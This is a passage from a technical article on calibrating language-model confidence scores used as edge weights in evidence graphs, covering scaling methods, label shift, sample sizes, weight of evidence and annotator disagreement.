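Dividing the logits by a temperature T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and then dividing by the total. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme and one below 1 makes them more extreme, but the most probable label stays the same. With T = 2, the newspaper column's probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 are replaced by their square roots, 0.949, 0.283 and 0.141. Dividing these by their total of 1.373 gives 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, so the signed weight falls from 0.88 to 0.59.

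| Passage | Original probabilities | With T = 2 | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, newspaper column | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.69, 0.21, 0.10) | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| B, long-running study | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.47, 0.33, 0.19) | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| C, trial | (0.20, 0.20, 0.60) | (0.27, 0.27, 0.46) | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| D, review | (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) | (0.40, 0.19, 0.40) | 0 | 0 |

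The claim score falls from 0.245 to 0.168. The weights shrink by different proportions, so the column now counts 2.1 times as much as the study, up from 1.8. Temperature scaling can also reverse the order of two signed weights. A passage with label probabilities (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) has a weight of 0.55, and one with (0.54, 0.45, 0.01) has a weight of 0.53. With T = 2, these weights become 0.28 and 0.42.

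To choose T, the builder computes the log loss on the labelled passages for a range of temperatures and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The formula leaves zeros unchanged, so the builder first has to replace any probabilities that the system has rounded to zero with a small positive number. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, did this for Laya, a small open model that returns a probability for each option. On questions with 12 options, the best temperature was 4.20 when they replaced the zeros with one billionth and 2.25 when they used 0.00005. The calibration error afterwards was about the same, but a builder who stores logits doesn't have to choose an arbitrary replacement.

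### Temperatures fitted to stance and entailment scores

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) corrects scores similar to edge weights. In its simulated town debate, a language model reads each comment and states a probability that the comment favours expanding rail over keeping roads. One person graded 100 comments on a scale from 0 to 1. Akbar and colleagues used 80 of them to fit a temperature for each model and the other 20 to test it.

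| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.89 | 0.101 | 0.052 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.15 | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.51 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.69 | 0.081 | 0.033 |

All four temperatures are above 1, so all four models were overconfident. The size of the improvement is much less certain. If the annotator's grades for five of the 20 test comments had each differed by 0.2, the ECE could have changed by 0.05, as much as it improved for GPT-5.4 mini.

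The simulation also shows that temperature scaling doesn't correct a lean towards one side. When the 20 simulated residents were easily persuaded, their average opinion should have stayed near its starting value of 0.50. Even with the fitted temperatures, it ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5.4 exaggerated opinions on both sides, so its errors cancelled. The other two models' errors leaned towards roads and accumulated with every comment. In the Claude runs, a mild opinion of 0.35 reached listeners as 0.24. The same model wrote and read the comments, so the lean could come from either step. Temperature scaling can't remove it in either case, because it moves both sides towards the middle by the same rule.

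In *BiCon-Gate*, Park and Zubiaga (2026) fitted a much higher temperature, 4.96, to a three-way NLI model using DialFact, a collection of claims from conversations. They used the corrected scores to check whether a reworded claim kept its meaning. At that temperature, an entailment probability of 0.999 becomes 0.70 if the other two labels share the rest equally. The model's raw probabilities must therefore have been far too extreme. The same temperature would ruin moderate probabilities like those in the coffee example, cutting the newspaper column's weight from 0.88 to 0.26. So a published temperature is no use for another model or kind of text.

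### Correcting a lean towards one label

Platt scaling adds a constant, which lets it correct a lean. For two labels, it fits a straight line to the log-odds:

corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

Temperature scaling is the special case where b is 0 and a is 1/T. Suppose a model overstates support, so that only 60% of the passages it scores at 0.70 support their claims. With a = 1 and b = −0.44, a score of 0.70 becomes 0.60 and a score of 0.50 becomes 0.39. Temperature scaling would leave 0.50 unchanged. The constant b can matter a great deal. In tests on automated code revision, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found temperature scaling generally ineffective, while Platt scaling worked about as well as more flexible methods.

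Vector scaling extends this to three labels by multiplying each label's logit by its own factor and adding its own constant, which makes six parameters. If a model overuses "support", the fitted constant for that label is negative. A constant of −0.5 would lower the long-running study's weight from 0.50 to 0.35. Dirichlet calibration also lets each label's corrected logit depend on the original probabilities of all three labels, which takes 12 parameters.

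Extra parameters help only if there are enough labelled examples to estimate them. *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) measured this using Qwen2.5 7B to predict one to five stars from product reviews and one of seven levels of sentiment from speech transcripts. The paper's method, also called CORDIAL, uses the order of the labels. It can shift the model's predicted distribution up or down the scale, stretch and widen it, and blend it with the overall share of each label. The table gives the log loss after each correction.

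| Correction | Beauty reviews, 20 labels | Beauty reviews, 200 labels | Speech, 20 labels | Speech, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.052 | 2.052 | 5.806 | 5.806 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.766 | 0.743 | 1.682 | 1.662 |
| Vector scaling | 0.953 | 0.593 | 1.729 | 1.283 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 1.181 | 0.539 | 2.020 | 1.221 |
| CORDIAL | 0.596 | 0.541 | 1.330 | 1.172 |

Giving all five star ratings equal probability would score 1.61, so the uncorrected model did worse than a uniform guess. Temperature scaling removed most of the excess with 20 labels but barely improved with another 180. Vector scaling was worse than temperature scaling at 20 labels and clearly better at 200. With 20 labels, vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration also often reversed the order of neighbouring readings, so a higher reading from the model led to a lower corrected prediction.

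Wang and colleagues give a rule for when the more flexible correction becomes worthwhile. Estimating d parameters from n labelled examples adds about d/(2n) to the log loss, so a correction with more parameters has lower log loss once n exceeds the number of extra parameters divided by twice its eventual advantage. With three possible labels, vector scaling has five more parameters than temperature scaling, so if its eventual advantage is 0.02, it becomes the better choice after about 125 examples. In their experiments, the rule predicted to within a factor of two when Dirichlet calibration would overtake CORDIAL.

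Oppose, neutral and support also form a scale, so CORDIAL could apply to edge weights. But one of its two versions would suit mixed evidence badly, because it replaces the model's distribution with a single peak around its average. That would make the review in the coffee example look neutral.

Some systems instead multiply the model's probabilities by a reliability factor and distribute the remaining probability according to the overall label shares. Wang and colleagues prove that this can't correct a model's bias toward one label. Suppose the shares are 0.5 for "support", 0.3 for "neutral" and 0.2 for the third label, and a model gives "support" a probability of 1 for a passage that is really neutral. With a reliability of 0.8, the corrected probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The 0.06 for "neutral" is less than the 0.30 it would get if the system ignored the model.

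### Isotonic regression

The corrections so far assume a particular shape of curve. Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of support never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled passages by score, then merges neighbouring groups wherever the share of supporting passages falls as the score rises. Suppose four equal groups with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 contain 10%, 50%, 40% and 90% supporting passages. The share falls between the middle two groups, so the method merges them and changes both scores to 0.45. For three labels, a builder can fit one such curve per label and rescale the results to sum to 1.

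Isotonic regression overfits easily because the shape of its curve isn't fixed in advance. When Khan and Misri fitted and tested it on the same questions, the average ECE across question types was 0.000. The average rose to 0.108 when they split the questions into five parts and corrected each part with a curve fitted on the other four. The same change made almost no difference to temperature scaling. Isotonic regression can also return exactly 0 or 1 when every labelled passage in the lowest or highest group has the same outcome. Log-odds are infinite at those values, so a rule that adds log-odds needs the corrected probabilities to be capped short of 0 and 1.

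### Corrections that need few or no new labels

Averaging over label orders, described earlier, needs no labelled passages. Order can matter a great deal. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reports that language models choosing the better of two answers gave consistent verdicts in only 40% to 85% of cases when the answers swapped places. But averaging does not remove errors that are the same in every order, including general overconfidence. The builder should average first and fit the correction to the averages, since those are the scores it will correct.

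Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, estimate how far to trust a model's confidence using the solved examples that many prompts already contain. The model predicts a label for each example as it processes the prompt, and these predictions can be checked against the known answers. Their small neural network, CalibFormer, takes the model's confidence on each example and whether the prediction was right, and estimates the chance that the next label is right. They trained it on three language models and ten tasks, then tested it on other models and tasks.

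For Phi-4-mini, a small open model, the average ECE over eight tasks was 0.257 with randomly chosen examples. Averaging over five orders of the examples lowered it to 0.214, a temperature fitted on the examples lowered it to 0.091, and CalibFormer lowered it to 0.072. Subtracting an estimate of the prompt's label bias, an approach related to the "N/A" test of Zhao and colleagues, raised it from 0.257 to 0.278. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, CalibFormer lowered the average ECE over four tasks from 0.122 to 0.045.

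Correcting with so few examples can make calibration worse when it is already good. On one task, temperature scaling raised Qwen3.5-9B's ECE from 0.049 to 0.070, while CalibFormer raised it only to 0.054. Neither method removes a bias toward one label, because both rescale the probabilities with a temperature, which CalibFormer estimates for each passage, and this leaves the top label unchanged. CalibFormer's test tasks included toxicity, customer intent and medical questions but no judgments of evidence, so a builder would still need labelled edges to check it.

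### When the mix of labels changes

Suppose a builder fits a correction on passages of which 50% support their claims, 30% are neutral and 20% oppose them. In a new collection, a broader search brings in more irrelevant text, and the shares become 20%, 60% and 20%. If passages with the same label look alike in both collections, the builder can multiply each probability by its label's new share divided by the old share, then rescale the results so they sum to 1. The long-running study's probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.24, 0.60 and 0.10, which rescale to 0.26, 0.64 and 0.11. Its signed weight falls from 0.50 to 0.15.

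A small random sample of labelled passages is enough to estimate the new shares, but the assumption behind the formula needs checking. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) distinguishes this case from one in which the passages change but each kind should still get the same labels. In that second case, the remedy is to give more weight to the labelled passages that resemble the new collection. If the meaning of a label has changed, for example because the guidelines now treat weak support as neutral, neither method helps and the builder needs new labels. Adjusting for the new shares also builds them into every edge, so a rule that adds log-odds would count them once per passage.

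### Why one curve cannot repair the ranking

With two labels, a single increasing correction can't move a low-scoring passage above a high-scoring one, so AUROC and the refinement loss stay the same, apart from small changes where the correction creates ties. If a model gives nearly all its answers the same confidence, as Gemma 3 4B did in Cacioli's test, a correction can replace that value with a more accurate one, but those answers will still have the same confidence as each other.

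Separate corrections for different groups can improve the ranking, because they move the groups relative to each other. Khan and Misri found that Laya's confidence was 0.22 too high on questions with 12 options and 0.05 too low on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled in the pooled ECE of 0.073. A single temperature for all questions raised the ECE to 0.173, but a separate temperature for each type of question lowered it to 0.039.

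They then simulated a system that answers only when it is confident enough to keep errors near 10%. It answered 6.9% of the questions with the original confidences and 46.3% with the corrected ones. With the original confidences but a separate cut-off for each question type, it answered 45.4%, so nearly all the benefit came from separating the question types. In an evidence graph, newspaper columns and trial reports might need separate corrections. Such groups can still be too broad. Among questions with three to five options, Laya was underconfident by 0.22 on Japanese texts and overconfident by 0.15 on Arabic ones.

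### Moving a correction to another topic or model

Corrections often lose some of their value on new material. When Khan and Misri fitted temperatures on six of their seven question sets and applied them to the seventh, the average ECE across question types fell from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 when the fit included examples from all seven sets. Calibration got worse on two of the seven sets, even though the same language model had written all the questions. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a learned correction carried over fairly well between two sets of factual questions but less well to a third, which had more questions about obscure subjects.

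A correction fitted on different problems or a different model can be worse than no correction. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested this on two sets of mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 82% of the easier set and 35% of the harder one. An isotonic correction fitted on the easier set lowered the ECE on the harder one by 0.209. But a correction fitted on the harder set raised the ECE on the easier one by 0.189, probably because it gave low confidence to answers that were mostly right. A correction fitted to another model, Qwen3 4B, did more harm, raising Llama's ECE on the easier set from 0.166 to 0.624. So a builder should label a fresh sample whenever the topic, the prompt or the model version changes.

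### How many labelled edges are enough

In Khan and Misri's comparison, cutting the average ECE across question types by about a third took 10 labels per type with temperature scaling, 20 with Platt scaling and 80 with isotonic regression. Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling at 40 labels per type, and at 320 its average ECE was 0.046, against 0.078 for temperature scaling. The questions were synthetic and a language model labelled them, so real passages may need more labels. Ma and colleagues saw large improvements with 50 examples, and the harder problems needed the fewest. Overconfidence shows up in the mistakes, and a random sample of 50 contains about 9 mistakes if the model is right 82% of the time and about 32 if it is right 35% of the time.

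Li reports even faster learning, but the figures are hard to trust. The task was to combine many models' votes on which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, a correction of the combined score needed 75 labels to reach a log loss of 0.01 when it used all 104 models, and more than 300 when it used only the five most accurate. On another, the log loss fell from 0.567 with 20 labels to 0.018 with 30. But in a related test, the correction raised accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9%, although its only input was one score per pair. With balanced labels, that would be possible only if the score already separated right from wrong almost perfectly but had its cut-off in the wrong place. More likely, the right answer nearly always had the same label, and the correction learned to choose that label every time. A builder can catch this fault by checking whether always giving the same answer scores well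 on the labelled set.

Fitting a curve takes fewer labels than showing that no lean remains. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias at the usual 5% significance level, a builder needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / bias²

labelled edges, where the variance is that of the difference between score and label. For the probability of support alone, 0.2 is a reasonable value. For signed weights it is higher, because the labels run from −1 to 1. If the probabilities in the coffee example were correct, it would average 0.53 over the four passages.

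| Bias to detect | Probability of support (variance 0.2) | Signed weight (variance 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 160 edges | 390 edges |
| 0.05 | 630 edges | 1,570 edges |
| 0.02 | 3,920 edges | 9,800 edges |

With 400 labelled edges, the chance of detecting a bias of 0.05 is about 60% for the probability of support and 30% for the signed weight. ECE is a less sensitive test of bias than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On 681 of Khan and Misri's questions, Laya's average confidence was 0.054 below its accuracy, a gap of about three standard errors. The ECE was also 0.054, but a perfectly calibrated model could score up to 0.052 by chance.

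The correction has its own error, which every edge shares. If the builder estimates a bias from m labelled edges and subtracts it from each of n new ones, the error in the estimate adds about n × σ/√m to the error of their sum, where σ is the standard deviation. Chance variation in the labels adds about √n × σ. The two are equal when n = m. So 400 labels are plenty for a claim with 20 passages, but with the same 400 labels, the correction error in a total over 10,000 edges would be five times the chance variation.

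## Certainty of a label, strength of support and disagreement among readers

When a system adds up edge weights, a passage weighted 0.9 changes the claim score almost twice as much as one weighted 0.5, which makes sense only if the first passage is stronger evidence. Calibration can't establish that, because the labels used to check calibration record only whether a passage supports the claim, not how strongly.

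### Three meanings of 0.7

Suppose a model gives "support" a probability of 0.7 for a passage about coffee and diabetes. The number could stand for any of these:

- Certainty: there is a 70% chance that "support" is the right label.
- Strength: the passage supports the claim to a fairly high degree.
- Agreement: 70 out of 100 careful readers would choose "support".

Certainty of a label, strength of support and disagreement among readers can each be high while another is low. Every careful reader may agree on the label for a dense table of results, while a weak model is only 70% certain of it. Readers may all agree that a newspaper column supports the claim but is weak evidence for it. Someone who knows how people read an ambiguous sentence can be almost certain that readers will split 70 to 30 over its label.

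### Weight of evidence

Statistics has a standard measure of strength. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the passage would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

likelihood ratio = P(passage | claim true) / P(passage | claim false)

Suppose a trial with a favourable result would turn up 40% of the time if coffee lowered the risk of diabetes, and 10% of the time if it did not. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so by Bayes' rule, learning of the trial multiplies the odds of the claim by 4 and adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the log-odds. The British statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of this ratio the weight of evidence. It is positive when a passage supports the claim, negative when it opposes the claim, and 0 when the passage is equally probable whether or not the claim is true.

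The probability of the claim given the passage also depends on how probable the claim was beforehand. The same trial could raise a claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.31, or from 0.90 to 0.97. Suppose a newspaper would print a column praising coffee 60% of the time if the claim were true and 50% of the time if it were false. The ratio is only 1.2, but the column would still raise the probability of a claim that started at 0.90 to 0.92. Someone who compared that 0.92 with the trial's 0.31 would wrongly conclude that the column was better evidence.

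### A certain label on weak evidence

Ranking two edges by certainty of label can give the opposite order from ranking them by strength of support. For example, one passage might be a social media post that reads "Coffee every day keeps diabetes away". The model gives "support" a probability of 0.99, but the likelihood ratio is 1.2, because people write such posts whether or not they are true. The other passage is a badly scanned report of a large trial, with the name of the drink illegible in places. There is a 60% chance that the drink is coffee, which would make the ratio 20, and a 40% chance that it is tea, which would make the report irrelevant.

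| | Post | Scanned trial |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "support" | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood ratio if it supports the claim | 1.2 | 20 |
| Signed weight | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Expected log-ratio | 0.99 × 0.18 = 0.18 | 0.60 × 3.00 = 1.80 |
| Probability of the claim afterwards, starting from 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The trial's expected log-ratio is ten times the post's, but its edge weight is about 40% lower. The expected log-ratio slightly overstates the trial's support. A reader who doesn't know which drink it was should average the two resulting probabilities, which gives 0.6 × 0.952 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Moving from 0.50 to 0.77 takes a log-ratio of 1.22, which is still almost seven times the post's.

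Both label probabilities in the table could be perfectly calibrated, so no correction fitted to labels would put the edges in the right order. The order is wrong because an NLI label describes what follows if the premise is true. If the post is true, the claim is certain, regardless of who wrote the post or why. The likelihood ratio does depend on who wrote it and why, because it includes the chance that someone would have written the same words if the claim were false.

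### Passages with the same label differ in degree

The labels are coarse even when every source is equally reliable. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, asked crowd workers how likely each hypothesis was, given its premise, for 61,597 pairs from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs based on photo captions. Workers answered with a slider that allowed very fine distinctions near 0 and 1, and the final score for each pair was the average of two or three answers. One premise was "A man is singing into a microphone." SNLI labels all five of these hypotheses neutral:

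| Hypothesis | Judged probability |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

Pairs with the other labels also received a range of probabilities. Workers gave 78% to one pair labelled as entailment, in which a boy hits a ball with a bat and the hypothesis is that he is playing in a baseball game. They gave 50% to a pair labelled as contradiction.

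A model trained only on labels loses much of this detail. When Chen and colleagues trained the language model BERT on 55,517 judged probabilities, its predictions correlated at 0.63 with the workers' judgments on new pairs. They also trained it on about 500,000 pairs that had only labels, replacing each label with the average probability for that label (0.93 for entailment, 0.43 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction). Despite nine times as much data, the correlation was only 0.50, and the predictions clustered around those three values. A new panel of three workers reached a correlation of 0.70, so people's judgments of degree are also noisy.

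These judgments are probabilities of the hypothesis given the premise, so they still don't measure how strongly the premise supports the hypothesis. If one photo in 100,000 shows a man singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium, learning that a man is singing into a microphone raises the probability from 0.00001 to 0.006, a likelihood ratio of about 600. The premise is then strong evidence for the hypothesis, even though the label is neutral, the judged probability is close to 0, and a signed weight based on the label would be 0. Chen and colleagues quote an older definition by Glickman and others that is closer to strength of support, in which a premise entails a hypothesis if it "increases the likelihood" of the hypothesis being true.

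Chen and colleagues also found that a version of BERT that saw only the hypothesis reached a correlation of 0.41 with the judgments, which suggests that the judgments partly reflect how plausible a hypothesis is by itself. They attribute the correlation to a hidden bias in how people wrote the SNLI hypotheses. Whatever the cause, information available without the premise can't measure how much the premise adds.

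A builder can remove the starting plausibility by asking the model for the probability of the claim twice, with and without the passage. The difference between the two log-odds is the log of the likelihood ratio. If the model gives the coffee claim 0.40 without the passage and 0.55 with it, the odds go from 0.67 to 1.22 and the ratio is 1.8. But errors in both answers affect the result. If the answer without the passage should have been 0.35, the ratio would be 2.3. If the long-running study was in the model's training data, the answer without the passage probably already reflects it. The passage would then add little, and the ratio would be too close to 1.

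### Models trained to estimate probabilities

Some specially trained models judge how strongly a text supports a statement better than general language models do. In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to estimate the probability of a statement given a text. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into bins and gave each bin its own token. The models learned to spread probability over those tokens, and the estimate is the mean of that distribution.

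The training data had three parts. The first was the Uncertain NLI judgments. The second was probability estimates from four open models that reasoned about sentence pairs. Where their estimates differed widely, another model rated each one's reasoning, and estimates with better reasoning got more weight. The third was comparisons, in which the model being trained only had to put two probabilities in the right order.

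The table gives the rank correlation between model scores and reference judgments on five test sets. For the first column, Wang and colleagues took the probabilities of the tokens "true" and "false" from Qwen2.5-14B and corrected them with temperature scaling. The second column is for two general models, GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, prompted to output a number.

| Test set | True/false token probability | Two prompted models | Fully trained 14B model |
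|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain NLI | 0.68 | 0.63 and 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Circa (indirect answers to yes-or-no questions) | 0.55 | 0.66 and 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GNLI (synthetic pairs from forums, blogs, medicine and other fields) | 0.84 | 0.76 and 0.80 | 0.82 |
| EntailmentBank (scientific explanations, rewritten) | 0.56 | 0.76 and 0.78 | 0.79 |
| e-CARE (causes and effects, rewritten) | 0.86 | 0.87 and 0.90 | 0.91 |

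The trained model comes first on four of the five sets, but by a wide margin only on Uncertain NLI, which supplied part of its training data. On the others it is barely ahead of the better prompted model, and both prompted models are far behind those of late 2026. The token probabilities come first on GNLI but last on EntailmentBank and Circa, so a builder can't assume that a good result on one kind of text will carry over to another. Some of the reference judgments came from language models instead of people.

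Two further tests come closer to measuring strength of support. They add sentences that make a hypothesis more or less likely, and count how often a model's probabilities are in the right order. On the version based on SNLI, the prompted models were right 75% and 77% of the time, the token probabilities 81%, and the trained model 89%. The trained model's training data included comparisons of the same kind, but a version trained only on the Uncertain NLI judgments still reached 85%. These scores measure the direction of the change, but adding up weights also requires knowing its size.

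Training continued to help in 2026. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) reports a mean squared error of 0.057 on the Uncertain NLI judgments for a trained model with 3 billion parameters. The model from Wang and colleagues had an error of 0.075, and a prompted Qwen3 32B had 0.106. A version of the small model trained to write the number as text had an error of 0.081, so part of the gain came from using the mean of a distribution. An error of 0.057 still means a typical estimate is off by about 0.24. Much of this could be noise in the judgments, since the panel of three workers had a squared error of 0.076 on a similar set.

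Under the instructions in *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference*, a claim that is plausible in general but unsupported by the evidence should get a low probability. An irrelevant passage and a contradicting one would then both score near 0. Anyone building a graph from such scores needs to distinguish the two, so they have to check separately whether the passage opposes the claim.

### Asking for a degree on a scale

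A builder can ask the model to rate how strongly a passage supports the claim, on a scale from 1 to 9, instead of asking for a probability. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of question on three collections of political text: 334 survey answers scored for fear of immigration, 935 campaign advertisements scored for negativity, and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings scored for grandstanding. The reference scores came from earlier studies in which people read two texts at a time and chose the more extreme one. A statistical model then placed all the texts on one scale, so that a larger gap between two scores means a higher chance that a reader would pick the higher-scoring text.

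The five open models that Licht and colleagues tested used few of the nine points on the scale. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Licht and colleagues therefore replaced the model's chosen score with the mean of the nine points, each weighted by its probability. The same method improved grading when models judged other models' answers.

In this format, the mean describes how strong the support is, and the spread describes the model's uncertainty about that strength. The single probability of "support" mixes the two.

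Weighting improved the scores for nearly every combination of model and prompt on two of the collections and for most combinations on the third. With five solved examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's weighted scores had rank correlations with the reference of 0.87 for fear, 0.92 for negativity and 0.66 for grandstanding. But weighting can do little for a model that puts almost all its probability on one point. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the advertisements about as well as Qwen2.5-72B, with a correlation of 0.90, but its typical error was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for Qwen. Llama's weighted scores still bunched near 0, 0.9 and 1. This bunching matters little for sorting passages but would distort a sum.

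People usually judge degree more reliably when they compare two texts than when they score one, but the models didn't. With five examples, weighted scoring of single texts did at least as well as comparing pairs and took much less computation. Wang and colleagues found the same for probabilities. On the neutral pairs from Uncertain NLI, two reasoning models reached rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.74 when they output a number, and 0.64 and 0.70 when they compared pairs.

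Human comparisons are still useful as training data. Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model, on 2,000 human comparisons per collection. Its correlations were then 0.89, 0.89 and 0.73, about as good as the best prompted model on the first two collections and better on the third. A builder could collect similar judgments by asking readers which of two passages should change an undecided person's mind more.

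A model can judge fear and negativity from a text's wording, but strength of evidence also depends on how a study was done and how often such results turn out to be wrong. The experiment therefore shows how to get a usable scale from a model, but leaves open whether models can judge evidence on it. A score of 7 also isn't a likelihood ratio. The prompt would have to tie the points to ratios, for example by defining 5 as no effect on the odds and 7 as multiplying them by 4, and someone would have to check that the model follows the definition.

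### When readers disagree

The discussion so far assumes that each passage has a right label. ChaosNLI, which Nie and colleagues published in 2020, tests this assumption with 100 annotators for each of more than 4,500 items from three older collections. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the majority of the 100 disagreed with the original label for 25% of the items from SNLI and 32% of those from MNLI, a similar collection with more varied texts. A model that always matched the new majority would therefore score only 68% against the original labels of the MNLI items. The ChaosNLI items are harder than average, so the majority would disagree with the original label less often in a typical collection, but a graph most needs good weights for hard passages.

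Some of the splits are between neighbouring labels. For example, 69 annotators said that the premise "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" contradicts the hypothesis "Annexing Cuba is a great idea", and 31 chose neutral. Other splits are between opposite labels. When the premise was "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis was "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it", 48 annotators chose entailment, 40 chose contradiction and 12 chose neutral. Readers who take "sorry" as an apology see a contradiction, and those who take it as a figure of speech don't. Adding annotators would give a more precise measurement of this split but wouldn't resolve it.

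Madaan and colleagues checked 40 of the MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found that all of them left some room for interpretation. They also compared the label probabilities of six base models with the annotators' votes. The larger models matched the votes more closely, but all six differed from the votes much more than two groups of people differed from each other. The models' label probabilities were therefore poor estimates of agreement among annotators, even though base models tend to be well calibrated in the ordinary sense.

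### Asking for the split

A model can predict disagreement among annotators better if the prompt asks about it. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared two ways of getting a distribution of labels from a model. In the first, the model stated the proportion of annotators who would give a text a certain label. In the second, it named the most likely human label ten times, and the share of each answer served as its probability. The comparison covered 120 settings, which combined four model sizes, three styles of reasoning, five datasets, and prompts with and without examples. The texts were posts that might contain hate speech, posts that express emotions, and pairs of chatbot answers.

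The stated proportion was closer to the real one than the repeated samples were in 92.5% of the settings, and in 98.3% when the test used only texts that divided the annotators. But the repeated samples were usually better at predicting the majority label, and the stated proportions did better in only 28.3% of those comparisons. This makes sense because a model that is sure 60% of readers would choose "support" should name "support" every time. The samples therefore show how certain the model is of the majority label but contain little information about the size of the majority. An evidence graph built from repeated samples would have the same limitation.

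Even the better method did badly on disputed texts. Ni and colleagues chose these so that the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators, so always answering 50% would be off by at most 17 percentage points. Without examples in the prompt, models trained to reason by reinforcement learning were off by 22 to 26 points on average, depending on the dataset. Always answering 50% isn't usable in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which texts are disputed. But the comparison shows that the models often predicted a clear majority where there was none.

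In 82% of comparisons on the disputed texts, these reasoning models did worse than ordinary chat models built from the same base. On randomly chosen texts the results were mixed. Asking the chat models to reason step by step usually helped. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a chat model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model relied mainly on the written guidelines, as if every annotator would apply them in the same way, while the chat model took more account of differences between annotators. Small models trained on thousands of human votes did better than any of the prompted models on all three emotion datasets, so anyone who needs to predict disagreement has good reason to collect several labels per passage.

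### What reasoning changes

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the reasoning from that of the model. Chen, Hull and colleagues gave ChaosNLI items to seven open reasoning models and read the label probabilities before and after the written reasoning. They then inserted each model's reasoning into the other models' prompts, which produced every combination of reasoning text and model.

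On the MNLI items, the reasoning text accounted for more than 99% of the variation in accuracy between combinations. Different models given the same reasoning almost always produced the same label. But the model accounted for 83.3% of the variation in the distance between the label probabilities and the human votes, and the reasoning text for only 8.7%. On the SNLI items, the corresponding shares for this distance were 67.7% and 22.2%.

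On MNLI, the reasoning text accounted for 38% of the variation in accuracy when it was cut off after eight tenths of its length, 65% after nine tenths, and nearly all of it when complete. The reasoning usually states a conclusion at the end. So the written reasoning determines the label, while the probabilities of the other labels depend mostly on which model reads that reasoning. Substituting better reasoning may correct an edge's sign without making its size more informative.

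The label probabilities moved closer to the human votes after reasoning in almost every case. This seems to conflict with Ni and colleagues' findings, but Chen and colleagues compared each reasoning model with itself before it had reasoned, while Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models. Chen and colleagues also turned the logits into probabilities by a rule other than the standard formula. They report that the split between text and model also held under the standard formula, but a builder who uses it may not see the same improvement in distance from the human votes.

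### Calibration without a single right label

Expected calibration error requires each prediction to be marked right or wrong, and it is not obvious how to do this when readers split 48 to 40. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) cites an argument by Baan and colleagues that the measure can't capture such disagreement. Ni and colleagues give an example in which 60% of annotators choose the majority label. A model that predicts this label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, even though its prediction doesn't reflect the 40% who disagreed.

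The opposite model, which reproduces the readers' vote shares exactly, does even worse. Suppose that 100 passages all have the votes of the "sorry" example, with 48% for support, 12% for neutral and 40% for oppose. The model's confidence is then 0.48 on every passage. If the majority label counts as right, its top label is always right, so its ECE is 0.52 and it looks badly underconfident. A correction fitted to majority labels would push its probabilities towards (1, 0, 0) and erase the information about how the readers' votes were split.

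One remedy is to define the true label as the label given by one reader drawn at random. Then 48% of these passages are labelled "support", and the model that reproduces the readers' shares is calibrated in the ordinary sense. A builder with one reader per passage can already measure this calibration, provided that the readers are a fair sample and nobody has settled their disagreements afterwards. But a model that gives every passage the overall shares would also be calibrated.

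Comparing distributions passage by passage is stricter. Lee and colleagues use a measure from Baan and colleagues that takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the readers' shares:

distance = ½ Σ |p(k) − share of readers choosing k|, summed over the labels k

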